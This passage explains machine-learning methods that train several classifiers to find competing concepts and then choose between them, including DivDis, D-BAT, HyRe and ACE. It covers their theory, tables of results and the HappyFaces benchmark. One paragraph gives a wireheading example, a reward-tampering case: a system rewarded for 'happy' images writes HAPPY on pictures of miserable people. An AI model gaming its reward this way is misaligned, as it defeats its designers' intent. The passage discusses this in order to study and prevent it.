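The ordinary ensemble shows that selection needs diversification. Selecting the better of its two members raised the score by 1.2 percentage points, which is within the reported margins of error. The labels could only pick between two networks that had both learned to rely mostly on the background. (The paper doesn't explain why an ensemble of two did so much better than a single network. The 7.0% comes from a separate table, so the comparison among the other three rows is the safer one.)

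Diversification needs a selection step because, in this test, the diversify stage would have trained the same two heads even if the labels had been meant to teach "water or land". The head that scored 82.4% would then have been the wrong one.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They paired attributes from the dataset's list of 40 and removed exceptions to each pairing from the source data. In one pair, "mouth slightly open" was the intended concept and "wearing lipstick" the spurious one. Nothing in the portraits determined which concept was the intended one, and the experimenters could have reversed them. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on this pair, compared with 59.3% for Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest error. On "wavy hair" paired with "high cheekbones", DivDis did worse than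 Group DRO, at 67.1% compared with 83.7%.

When each concept had its own head, a few labels were enough. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two methods that used 128. One added the labeled target images to ordinary training, and the other trained a network on the source data and then retrained its last layer on the target images. Both had to learn a new rule from the labels, whereas DivDis only had to choose between two it had already learned. DivDis also had the advantage of using unlabeled target images, which the other methods didn't use.

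DivDis needed the fewest labels on MNIST-CIFAR, where each input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and the intended concept is the vehicle. In the source data, a zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck. The target data pair them freely, so the mix rate is about 0.5. One actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying succeeded with 32. If the heads had been perfect, about 5 random labels would have been enough, but DivDis's accuracy on vehicles was only a little over 75%. A head that followed the digit would score about 50%, so the accuracy gap was roughly 0.25, for which the general bound gives about 140 labels.

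Several features of these tests helped DivDis. According to Daniels and colleagues, bird type and background disagree on about half of the images in the Waterbirds target data and are statistically independent, as the mutual-information penalty assumes. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later found that the best choice of learning algorithm depends on the unlabeled data.

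The regularizer can also favor one concept. About 77% of the Waterbirds source images have the more common label. According to Daniels and colleagues' figures, about 79% of the target images show the more common kind of bird, but the backgrounds are evenly split. If the regularizer uses the source proportions, a head that follows the bird matches them almost exactly, while a head that follows the background does not. Someone who assumes that label proportions stay the same could use this difference to choose a head without any target labels. Worst-group accuracy was still 77.5% without the regularizer, so this effect was not the main reason for DivDis's success.

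Researchers may also use target labels before the selection step, to tune the strength of the penalties. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out source data is a good enough guide for this tuning. Their evidence comes from the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which still contains exceptions to the correlation, so a classifier that uses only the background makes mistakes. When the correlation is complete, such a classifier fits the source data perfectly. Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis's loss on held-out source data was uncorrelated with its target error in that case. A researcher who tunes on target labels instead has already used some information about which concept was intended.

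Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a correlation that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis scored 0.737, compared with 0.717 for standard training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was much smaller than on Waterbirds, and it relied on some prior knowledge, because the researchers had selected the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain.

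### Choosing by looking at heat maps

Lee and colleagues' third way to choose a head uses Grad-CAM heat maps instead of target labels. These maps show which regions of an image most affected a network's score for a label. A person can compare two heads' maps on a source image and keep the head whose map highlights the right region.

They demonstrated this on a random source image from MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads gave the same label, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. The researchers could therefore select the vehicle head from one image using, in their words, "nothing beyond what was used during training". They chose that head because, as they write in the same sentence, "we know that the true predictive feature is the CIFAR image". The training data did not contain that knowledge, since its labels fit the digit just as well.

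Lee and colleagues suggest that software could make the comparison using the boxes and outlines that people have drawn around objects in some image collections. This moves the human choice earlier, because an annotator who outlines the cow but not the grass has already indicated which part of the picture matters.

Heat maps also help only when the concepts occupy different parts of the image, as a digit and a vehicle do, or a cow and the grass around it. A map centered on the lips would fit either an open mouth or lipstick. Sunshine and a tank also overlap, because sunshine affects the whole picture.

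*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that people struggle to spot a shortcut they don't already suspect. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag, and half of the participants were told about possible signals. No type of explanation led the uninformed participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers. Only TCAV, which tests how much a network depends on a concept that the user names, led the informed participants to do so. The median rating of the faulty classifier with TCAV was 2 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation.

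The study included SmoothGrad, another kind of heat map, but not Grad-CAM. Its participants also judged one classifier at a time, whereas a DivDis user sees two heads side by side, and the contrast may help them notice a feature they would otherwise have missed. But noticing the feature doesn't tell them whether it is the intended one. As Adebayo and colleagues put it, "Domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious."

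Experiments with Grad-CAM have given mixed results. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by a colored patch added to the training images. It then mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the network's reliance on the patch. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to recognize cars by a white square in the corner. Grad-CAM's peak fell on that corner in every image with the square and in 92% of the images without it. The textbook concludes that such tools can reveal a shortcut "but only if you know to check". DivDis faces an easier version of this problem because, under complete correlation, every source image contains features of both concepts.

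### Later methods

Two 2025 papers report better results than DivDis's 82.4% on completely correlated Waterbirds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports 83.0%, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* reports 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for its best baseline. The papers use different setups, so small gaps between their results mean little.

The newer methods get information about the intended concept in other ways. The superclass method uses the broader category of the classes, in this case birds, to direct the network towards relevant features. *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses 124 pairs of images to show which changes shouldn't affect the answer. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate foreground from background, using 287 roughly marked images, and then generates new training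 images. All three replace a label on a waterbird over land with some other indication that the bird matters and the background doesn't. *Invariance Pair Guidance* also includes a reversed version of Waterbirds, where the task is to recognize the background. For that task, pairs that keep the bird and change the scenery would wrongly train the network to ignore the background.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which shares two of DivDis's three authors, revisits the selection step. Its method, HyRe, keeps all the heads and predicts with their weighted average. The weights start equal, and each is multiplied by exp(−L), where L is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few labeled target examples. If two heads disagree on one labeled example, the head that got it right ends up with 73% of the weight. After five such examples, it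 has more than 99%.

The researchers applied HyRe mainly to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. People want different things from a chatbot, so a single set of training data can support several legitimate concepts, and a few labels from one user indicate which ones suit that user. In a test with 100 heads, weighting the heads worked better than choosing one. When the researchers sharpened the weights until one head had almost all the weight, accuracy was 92.9% with either one label or 20. With the normal weights, it rose from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with 20.

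Active querying, which worked so well on MNIST-CIFAR, made little difference here. With one label, random querying was about a percentage point better than either of two active strategies. With 40 labels, it reached 88.8%, compared with 89.0% and 89.8% for the active strategies. This is probably because HyRe doesn't train its heads to disagree. An image of a cow in the desert can separate a head that classifies by animal from one that classifies by background, but there may be no single input that separates the good heads from the bad among a hundred that differ by degrees.

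HyRe also depends on what the heads have learned. On four datasets with other kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, reweighting the heads did no better than a plain average. The researchers suspect that no weighting of their heads could have produced the right behavior.

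## D-BAT and a study that assumed a perfect chooser

While Lee and colleagues were developing DivDis, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar method in *Agree to Disagree*, called D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training"). D-BAT trains its candidates one after another, the first in the ordinary way and the second to fit the source labels while contradicting the first on unlabeled inputs.

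The order matters because of simplicity bias. When a simple feature and a complex one predict the labels equally well, a network tends to learn the simple one and may ignore the other completely. An ordinary model trained on colored digits will usually learn the color. A second model that has to contradict the first can't rely on color too, so training pushes it toward the shape. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found this unstable and liable to lose the simplest solution. They wanted to keep that solution because they couldn't know in advance which features were misleading, so "the simplest predictor is still of importance".

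### The agreement loss

For each unlabeled input, D-BAT computes an agreement loss from the two models' probabilities:

agreement loss = −log [p₁(yes) × p₂(no) + p₁(no) × p₂(yes)]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99% sure of "yes":

| Second model's probability of "yes" | Chance of different answers | Agreement loss |
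|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The second model minimizes its ordinary training loss on the source data plus α times the agreement loss on the unlabeled data. In the experiments, α ranged from one millionth to 1. With more than two models, each new one has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

D-BAT's loss is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on every unlabeled input. DivDis penalizes mutual information, which is no lower for such a pair than for two copies of one model. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use" for this reason. They give an example in which the two correct classifiers disagree on every unlabeled input, so minimizing mutual information leads to a wrong classifier.

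The tank photographs show the opposite problem. If two models had learned "sunny" and "tank" and were 99% sure of every answer, they would agree on 750 of the 1,000 target photographs and have an average agreement loss of 2.95. Replacing the "tank" model with one that gave even odds on every target photograph would lower the loss to 0.69, and replacing it with one that reversed "sunny" everywhere would lower it to 0.02. The agreement loss therefore ranks the correct pair last.

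### What D-BAT assumes

Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from an assumption that at least one function is optimal on both the source and the target data. If so, some function that fits the source data also gives the intended labels on the target. The first model's target error then can't exceed its disagreement with whichever source-fitting function contradicts it most:

target error of h₁ ≤ max over h₂ of disagreement(h₁, h₂)

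where h₂ ranges over the functions that are optimal on the source data. D-BAT's second model is an attempt to find this maximum. Rosenfeld and Garg later based their error limit on much the same reasoning.

The assumption excludes target tasks unrelated to the source labels. It doesn't favor "tank" over "sunny", because both fit the source labels and whichever one the Army meant is also optimal on the target.

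Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows, in a simplified setting, that the second model learns the concept the first missed. Suppose the source data contain only red ones, labeled "yes", and green zeros, labeled "no", and the first model has learned "red". The unlabeled data contain red zeros and green ones in equal numbers. To contradict the first model, the second must answer "no" to the red zeros and "yes" to the green ones. To fit the source labels, it must also answer "yes" to the red ones and "no" to the green zeros. These four answers make up the rule "one", which depends only on shape.

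The proof also holds with color and shape exchanged, so if the first model had learned "one", the second would learn "red". The theorem does not identify which of the two the labels were meant to teach. It applies when every unlabeled input is a disagreement input, which is a mix rate of 1.

### How the experiments chose between the models

Pagliardini and colleagues write that a user can average the models' predictions or select one model "if given some labeled data from the downstream task". For their main results, they trained two models and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy.

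Researchers compare models on validation data, which are labeled examples kept out of training. These examples often come from the same distribution as the training data. If the concepts were completely correlated in that distribution, the examples could not separate them, and the choice between two well-trained models would be close to arbitrary.

The paper's appendix shows that this was not the case here. The experiments used three completely correlated datasets. In Colored-MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own color. The other two, called dominoes, place a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a coat or dress in one dataset and a car or truck in the other. In all three, the misleading feature was random in the validation data, as it was in the test data. A validation image could show a 1 in the color that the source data reserved for 5, together with the label "1". Such labels distinguish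 shape from color, and the researchers used them to pick the model.

| Dataset | Intended concept | Misleading feature | Standard training | Better D-BAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Digit shape | Color | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST/Fashion-MNIST dominoes | Clothing | Digit | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST/CIFAR dominoes | Vehicle | Digit | 50.0% | 73.3% |

Guessing would score 10% on Colored-MNIST and 50% on the dominoes. The large gains are good evidence that D-BAT can find a concept that ordinary training misses, but not that it can tell which concept was intended, because labeled target data supplied that information.

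If the ten colors are equally common in the Colored-MNIST validation data, the mix rate is 0.9, so one label would usually separate two accurate models. Pagliardini and colleagues don't report how their results depend on the number of validation labels.

In a second set of tests, the unlabeled images differed from the test images. For the vehicle dominoes, they showed frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. Training the second model to disagree with the first on these images still pushed it away from the digit, but accuracy rose less, to 58.0% instead of 73.3%. For Colored-MNIST, the training data contained the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabeled data contained randomly colored digits from 5 to 9. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. The validation data again had random colors or digits.

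The choice between models relied less on target labels in the experiment on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, because the validation labels came from a different hospital than the test images. D-BAT scored 93.1%, compared with 80.3% for standard training. The researchers still needed labels from outside the source data to choose between the models and to set α. The concepts in Camelyon17 are also not known to be completely correlated, so the dataset is a weaker test of the problem than the dominoes.

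### What averaging gives

Averaging the two models' predictions needs no target labels. For a photograph of a tank under cloud, a model that has learned "tank" might give "yes" a probability of 0.99, and one that has learned "sunny" a probability of 0.01. The average of 0.5 shows the user that the models conflict, but not which one is right.

If the system must answer anyway and breaks such ties at random, it will get about 12.5% of the target photographs wrong, whether the Army meant "tank" or "sunny". No classifier can guarantee a lower error at this mix rate, so averaging can limit the error caused by not knowing the intended concept.

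Averaging two opposing predictions gives a tie only if the models are equally confident. If the "sunny" model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the "tank" model gives it only 0.80, the average is 0.405 and the answer is "no". The average follows the more confident model, though its confidence is no evidence that it learned the intended concept. Averaging may therefore favor whichever concept is easier to learn.

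Pagliardini and colleagues don't report how averaging the models performs on the three completely correlated datasets. On a version of Waterbirds where 5% of the source images break the correlation, the average of two D-BAT models scored 87.5%, compared with 88.7% for the model selected by validation accuracy. On Camelyon17, the figures were 91.9% and 93.1%.

The D-BAT paper tested averaging mainly as a way to measure uncertainty. In one experiment, ensembles learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and then classified artificial blends of the two, including extreme blends that lay well beyond either digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the digits, whereas D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the extreme blends. In another experiment, ensembles trained on five kinds of image classified images of unfamiliar things. Ordinary ensembles often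 gave an answer more than 90% probability, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 70%.

An operator can use this uncertainty to decide when to ask a person. Averaging discards some useful information, however, because it also gives 0.5 when both models are individually unsure. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, propose a score that keeps this information. For each possible label, it takes the highest probability that any model gives, and then it averages these figures over the labels:

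| Two models' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Only the last row is a conflict between two confident models, and only there is the score high.

Training candidate classifiers to disagree can also make them inaccurate. Rubinstein and colleagues adapted D-BAT to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The version that was best at detecting corrupted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary validation images correctly, compared with about 85% for a single standard model. Such an ensemble may be useful for detection, but it is a poor set from which to choose a classifier.

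Later work still uses disagreement as a warning. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads with different biases and treats unlabeled inputs as likely outliers when the heads disagree on them. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clean satellite and aerial images and disagree on blurred ones. These methods help find unfamiliar inputs, but they would wrongly treat the cloudy tanks as outliers.

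### D-BAT and DivDis with an oracle

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (ICLR 2024). To study how well the methods produce candidates, they assumed "an oracle that chooses the best available hypothesis". In oracle selection, the evaluator reports the score of whichever candidate does best on the true target labels. Their figures therefore show what a user could achieve with a perfect choice, and a user with few or no labels may do worse.

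Their main theoretical example is a square divided into four quarters. The source data lie in the upper left, labeled "no", and the lower right, labeled "yes". The intended concept is "right half", and its rival is "bottom half". Both fit the source labels but disagree in the upper right and lower left. The candidates are straight lines through the center, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

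Benoit and colleagues suppose that the first model has learned "bottom half" and ask which second model each method would find. For a fair comparison, they use a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains its models one after the other. Their Proposition 1 gives the answer for two mix rates.

At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabeled points lie in the upper right and lower left. D-BAT looks for a rule that contradicts "bottom half" on all of them. "Right half" and "top half" both do this, but "top half" gets every source label wrong, so D-BAT finds "right half", the intended concept. DivDis looks for a rule that is statistically independent of "bottom half", which here means agreeing with it on half of the points. The line that does this and fits the source labels is a diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, a compromise between the two concepts that matches neither.

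At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabeled points cover the whole square evenly. "Right half" now agrees with "bottom half" on exactly half of the points, so DivDis finds the intended concept. D-BAT still penalizes any agreement with "bottom half", and only "top half" disagrees with it everywhere. In the proof, the models assign every answer a probability of 0 or 1, so a single point of agreement makes the agreement loss infinite. D-BAT therefore selects "top half" regardless of the source labels.

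For mix rates between these values, the proof gives the angle of DivDis's line. Written in terms of the mix rate m, the line leans away from the correct vertical boundary by arctan(2 − 1/m). From this angle one can work out how accurate each method's second model would be on points spread evenly over the square:

| Mix rate | D-BAT, in theory | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
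| 0.75 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

(The sudden drop for D-BAT comes from the assumption of complete certainty. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers, D-BAT's line turned gradually from "right half" to "top half" as the mix rate fell.)

An oracle can't repair these failures. At a mix rate of 1, DivDis produces "bottom half", which is right on 50% of the square, and the diagonal, which is right on 75%. The oracle picks the diagonal because the intended concept isn't one of the options.

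The example also depends on which concept is intended. If the intended concept were "bottom half", ordinary training would already have learned it, and an oracle would score 100% at every mix rate. Proposition 1 is about finding a concept that ordinary training misses.

### Changing the unlabeled images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two kinds of dominoes, varying how often the digit matched the picture below it in the unlabeled images. As in the square, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best mix rate, even when an oracle chose the model. Both methods got worse as the mix rate fell below 0.5, and near zero they did no better than chance. The tank photographs have a mix rate of 0.25, which is in this range.

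Changing the weight on disagreement did not remove the pattern, nor did training more models. But the pattern was much weaker on celebrity portraits, where hair color was the intended concept and gender the misleading one:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method was best where the theory predicts, but by less than two percentage points. D-BAT's supposed advantage over DivDis disappeared at a mix rate of 1.

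D-BAT's original results also fit the theory imperfectly. The digits in those dominoes were random, so the mix rate was about 0.5. D-BAT should do badly at that rate, but it reached 94.8% on clothing. One possible reason is that Benoit and colleagues gave disagreement a weight of 5 in their main tests, while Pagliardini and colleagues never went above 1. With a smaller weight, the source labels have more influence on the second model and can keep it from contradicting the first everywhere. The weight can't be the whole explanation, because Benoit and colleagues saw the same pattern when they chose the best weight for each mix rate. The mix rate matters, but the size of its effect depends on the dataset and the training.

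A user with only unlabeled photographs may not know the mix rate, or therefore which method suits them. Daniels and colleagues criticize both methods for this, saying the losses contain hidden assumptions about how the concepts are related on the target data. Their own method, ACE, instead requires the user to specify a lower bound on the mix rate. Marchant and colleagues object that nobody has proved that minimizing D-BAT's loss maximizes disagreement.

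### When the intended concept is not among the candidates

The colored digits show that a set of candidates can omit the intended concept even when training goes perfectly. Four rules fit the labels on the red ones and green zeros: "red", "one", "red and one", and "red or one". D-BAT returns "red" and "one". If the labels were meant to teach "red and one", the right answer for every red zero and green one is "no", and each of D-BAT's models gets half of them wrong. More labels would reveal that both models are bad, but choosing between them could not produce a better one.

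Benoit and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that training more candidates is an unreliable remedy if the candidates are only required to disagree. Suppose four photographs all show tanks under cloud, so the intended answer is always "yes". One candidate answers "no" to all four. Six others each answer "yes" to a different pair of photographs and "no" to the other two. A flexible network could learn any of these seven rules and still fit the source labels. Every two candidates disagree on at least half of the photographs, so the set is very diverse. But no candidate is right on more than two of the four, so even an oracle choosing from all seven would do no better than chance.

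The proof extends this construction using the Hadamard code, a tool from coding theory. For 1,000 target photographs, it gives 1,999 candidates, none more than 50% accurate, that disagree with each other on at least half of the photographs. This shows that such sets exist, but not that training tends to find them. Real networks learn some rules far more readily than others, and training will only find the intended concept if this preference leads towards it.

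Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT and DivDis often find rules other than the intended one. To measure how naturally a rule suits a network, they trained two copies of the network, from different starting points, on labels produced by that rule and counted how often the copies agreed on new inputs. On a task built from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the copies agreed 63% of the time for random labels, 83% for the intended concept, and 82% and 81% for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis found. Those rules were therefore regular and learnable, but they matched the intended labels only 60.1% and 57.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

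Pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before the task itself, can make a large difference. Benoit and colleagues compared kinds of pretraining and architectures. For Waterbirds with complete correlation, the figures are worst-group accuracies. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of household and office items, and its figures are average accuracies on photographs after training on clip art and product pictures.

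| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
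| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

(The 70.5% for DivDis on Waterbirds is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the images and switched off DivDis's data augmentation, which alters training images at random.)

The second-best network scored between 10 and about 20 percentage points lower than the best. No network was best on both datasets, so a user could not just adopt the one that did best in someone else's test. The best network in every column had learned from ImageNet's labels, which people had written to name the things in the photographs. Some of the information about the intended concept may therefore have come from those people, but the 22.7% shows that it wasn't sufficient on its own.

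Extra candidates did not make up for a worse network. On Waterbirds, using the second-best network for DivDis, the best of two heads scored 49.4% and the best of five scored 48.4%. D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1% because the third, fourth and fifth models all scored about 45%. In a separate test with up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew. The researchers suspect that its loss becomes hard to minimize with so many pairs of heads.

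The best network can also change with the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task from CIFAR-10 in which three rules agreed on the source data: the intended concept, a rule favored by a simple network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a rule favored by ResNet-18. When the intended concept and the MLP's rule disagreed on every unlabeled image, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the MLP and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When the intended concept and ResNet-18's rule disagreed on every unlabeled image instead, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The source labels and the intended concept were the same in both cases. D-BAT succeeded when contradicting the first model happened to give the intended answer. The researchers chose the images to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it is possible but doesn't indicate how common it is.

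At ImageNet scale, training models to disagree may not even improve the set an oracle chooses from. Rubinstein and colleagues found that five ordinary models trained with varied settings outperformed dedicated diversification methods when an oracle chose the model. When they averaged the models' predictions instead, their own diversified ensemble did best. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, it scored 48.7% with five models and 53.8% with 50, compared with 44.7% for a single model.

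Rubinstein and colleagues also looked at the ImageNet-R pictures on which their models disagreed most. One was officially labeled "cowboy hat", but its drawing style made "comic book" a valid label too. An oracle would mark "comic book" wrong because whoever labeled the picture had decided that the hat was what mattered.

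## HappyFaces and ACE: tests that reward finding both concepts

When an oracle picks the better of two models, the result doesn't reflect how good the other one is. In 2022 the company Aligned AI released a test that takes both models into account. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents HappyFaces, a set of images, each showing a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labeled images, every smiling face is marked HAPPY and every other face is marked SAD. The unlabeled images include all four combinations of face and word. A validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers, and the company withheld a similar set for testing.

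In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls this a toy model of wireheading, in which a system earns its reward by tampering with the signal instead of doing what its designers wanted. For example, a system rewarded for "happy" images might learn to write HAPPY on pictures of miserable people. Aligned AI also considers the opposite case, in which the designers wanted to extract text from images, so a classifier that relies on facial expressions has misgeneralized.

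An entry therefore has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. Its score is their average accuracy on the balanced images:

| What the two classifiers learned | Accuracy on expressions | Accuracy on text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned text | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Both learned expressions | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Both guess when face and word conflict | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
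| One learned each | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The score of 0.75 recurs because half of the balanced images are disagreement inputs, where any answer is right for exactly one of the two concepts. On the other half, one answer is right for both. Two copies of the same classifier therefore score 0.75 if they get the half where the concepts agree right, regardless of their answers on the disagreement inputs. A perfect expression classifier would serve a user who wants to detect smiles far better than a perfect text classifier would, but two copies of either get the same score on HappyFaces.

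Aligned AI set two targets for others to beat. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of the test images. The company's methods achieved this at a mix rate of 10%, with a score of 0.925. The second is the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30% (the normalized area under the curve), and their average was 0.903. Measured from the floor of 0.75, the two results are about 70% and 61% of the way to a perfect score. DivDis, which Aligned AI ran for comparison, works best at a mix rate of about 50%, well above this range. Aligned AI chose low rates because it wanted methods that need few disagreement inputs, and ultimately just one.

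None of this establishes whether the labels were about smiles or words. Aligned AI settles that after training by asking a person one question, which is how to classify an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY. "Sad" selects the expression classifier, and "happy" selects the text classifier. Aligned AI points out that this uses the person's time better than labeling an unfamiliar image for its own sake, since the answer applies to every other image of that kind.

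Two classifiers also make it easier to find an image worth asking about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that one model's uncertainty is a poor guide when the model has learned a spurious correlation, because it is confident about many of the inputs it gets wrong, and choosing uncertain inputs misses those errors. A text classifier could be just as confident when the word HAPPY appears on an unsmiling face as when it appears on a smiling one.

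At a score of 0.925, one question would usually be enough. Suppose the two classifiers are equally accurate and make all their mistakes on disagreement inputs. Each is then right on 85% of those inputs. If their mistakes are also independent, both are right 97% of the time when they give different answers to a disagreement input. In the other 3%, both are wrong, so a correct human answer selects the wrong classifier.

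### Who decides that there are two concepts

Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that having only two models in HappyFaces is "a human judgment of what features are important". In his example, images of a zero above another zero are labeled "zero", and images of a one above another one are labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of either zero would also be enough to predict the label, as would hundreds of other pieces.

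The choice of unlabeled images helps determine which concepts a method can find. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful features are the top and bottom digits. If they mix the left and right halves of digits instead, other features diverge. Aligned AI mixed facial expressions with words in its unlabeled images, so its benchmark rewards finding those two concepts.

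A full Bayesian learner would start with a prior over concepts that already included both "smiling" and "says HAPPY". The methods Aligned AI had in mind generate a hypothesis only when an unlabeled image makes it relevant. The designers therefore don't have to write out a prior over every possible concept, but they also have no prior for ranking the two concepts the methods generate.

One commenter on the post suggested getting both classifiers by clustering. The method sorts the unlabeled images into four clusters, then finds the two that also appear in the labeled data, A (mostly "happy") and B (mostly "sad"). The remaining clusters, C and D, should contain the images on which the two concepts disagree. One classifier answers "happy" for A and C, and the other answers "happy" for A and D.

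If the clusters are right, one of these is the expression classifier and the other is the text classifier, but the method doesn't determine which is which, because swapping the names of C and D gives the same pair. The method also assumes that C and D get different labels, which excludes two other rules that fit the labels: "happy" for A alone (smiling and HAPPY) and "happy" for A, C and D (smiling or HAPPY).

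The commenter didn't expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels, and thought a failure might mean that two classifiers were too few. Faces also differ in age, hair and lighting, any of which could produce a different set of four clusters.

An easier way to do well would be to crop the images and train one classifier on the face and the other on the word. Another commenter, who wanted to run a contest with the dataset, asked how to prevent this. The reply was that cropping would be cheating, since entrants would be using "their own implicit knowledge of what the features are". One objection to this was that anyone buying such a system for real use would want that knowledge built in. Aligned AI agreed, and described its method as something to add to a model that knowledgeable engineers had already trained and were monitoring. Cropping would give entrants the two concepts,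 but they would still need to know which one the labels were meant to teach.

A contest followed in 2023. EffiSciences' *New hackathon* announced a dataset of old and young faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them. In the labeled images, the word always matched the face. The announcement identifies the intended concept by stating that the task is to classify old and young people, but an algorithm that received only the images did not have this information.

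### How ACE separates the concepts

Daniels and colleagues published ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in 2025. Like DivDis, it trains several heads on a shared network, and the experiments use two. Both heads learn the source labels in the ordinary way but differ slightly on the target inputs, as separately initialized classifiers usually do. ACE amplifies the largest of these differences.

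With two heads, there are two *disagreement groups*: inputs that head 1 labels "happy" and head 2 labels "sad", and inputs with those labels reversed. ACE estimates the chance that an input belongs to a group by multiplying the two heads' probabilities. Here is a made-up batch of five unlabeled HappyFaces images, seen by two partly trained heads:

| Image | Head 1's probability of "happy" | Head 2's probability of "happy" | Chance of "happy", "sad" | Chance of "sad", "happy" |
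|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: smiling, HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B: smiling, SAD | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| C: unsmiling, HAPPY | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| D: smiling, SAD | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| E: unsmiling, SAD | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For each group, ACE selects the k inputs most likely to belong to it (the "top k"). The user sets k by giving a lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is 0.4 and is split evenly between the two groups, each group gets 0.2 of the batch, which is one image. ACE selects C for the "happy", "sad" group and B for the "sad", "happy" group.

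It then treats the group's labels as if they were real. Head 1 trains on C as "happy" and B as "sad", while head 2 trains on C as "sad" and B as "happy". These invented labels are *pseudo-labels*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that each head gives to its pseudo-label:

- C: −log 0.80 − log 0.45 = 1.02
- B: −log 0.60 − log 0.70 = 0.87

ACE averages the loss within each group, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss on the source labels. In this example, training pushes head 1 towards following the word and head 2 towards following the expression. If the heads had started leaning the other way, they would have swapped roles.

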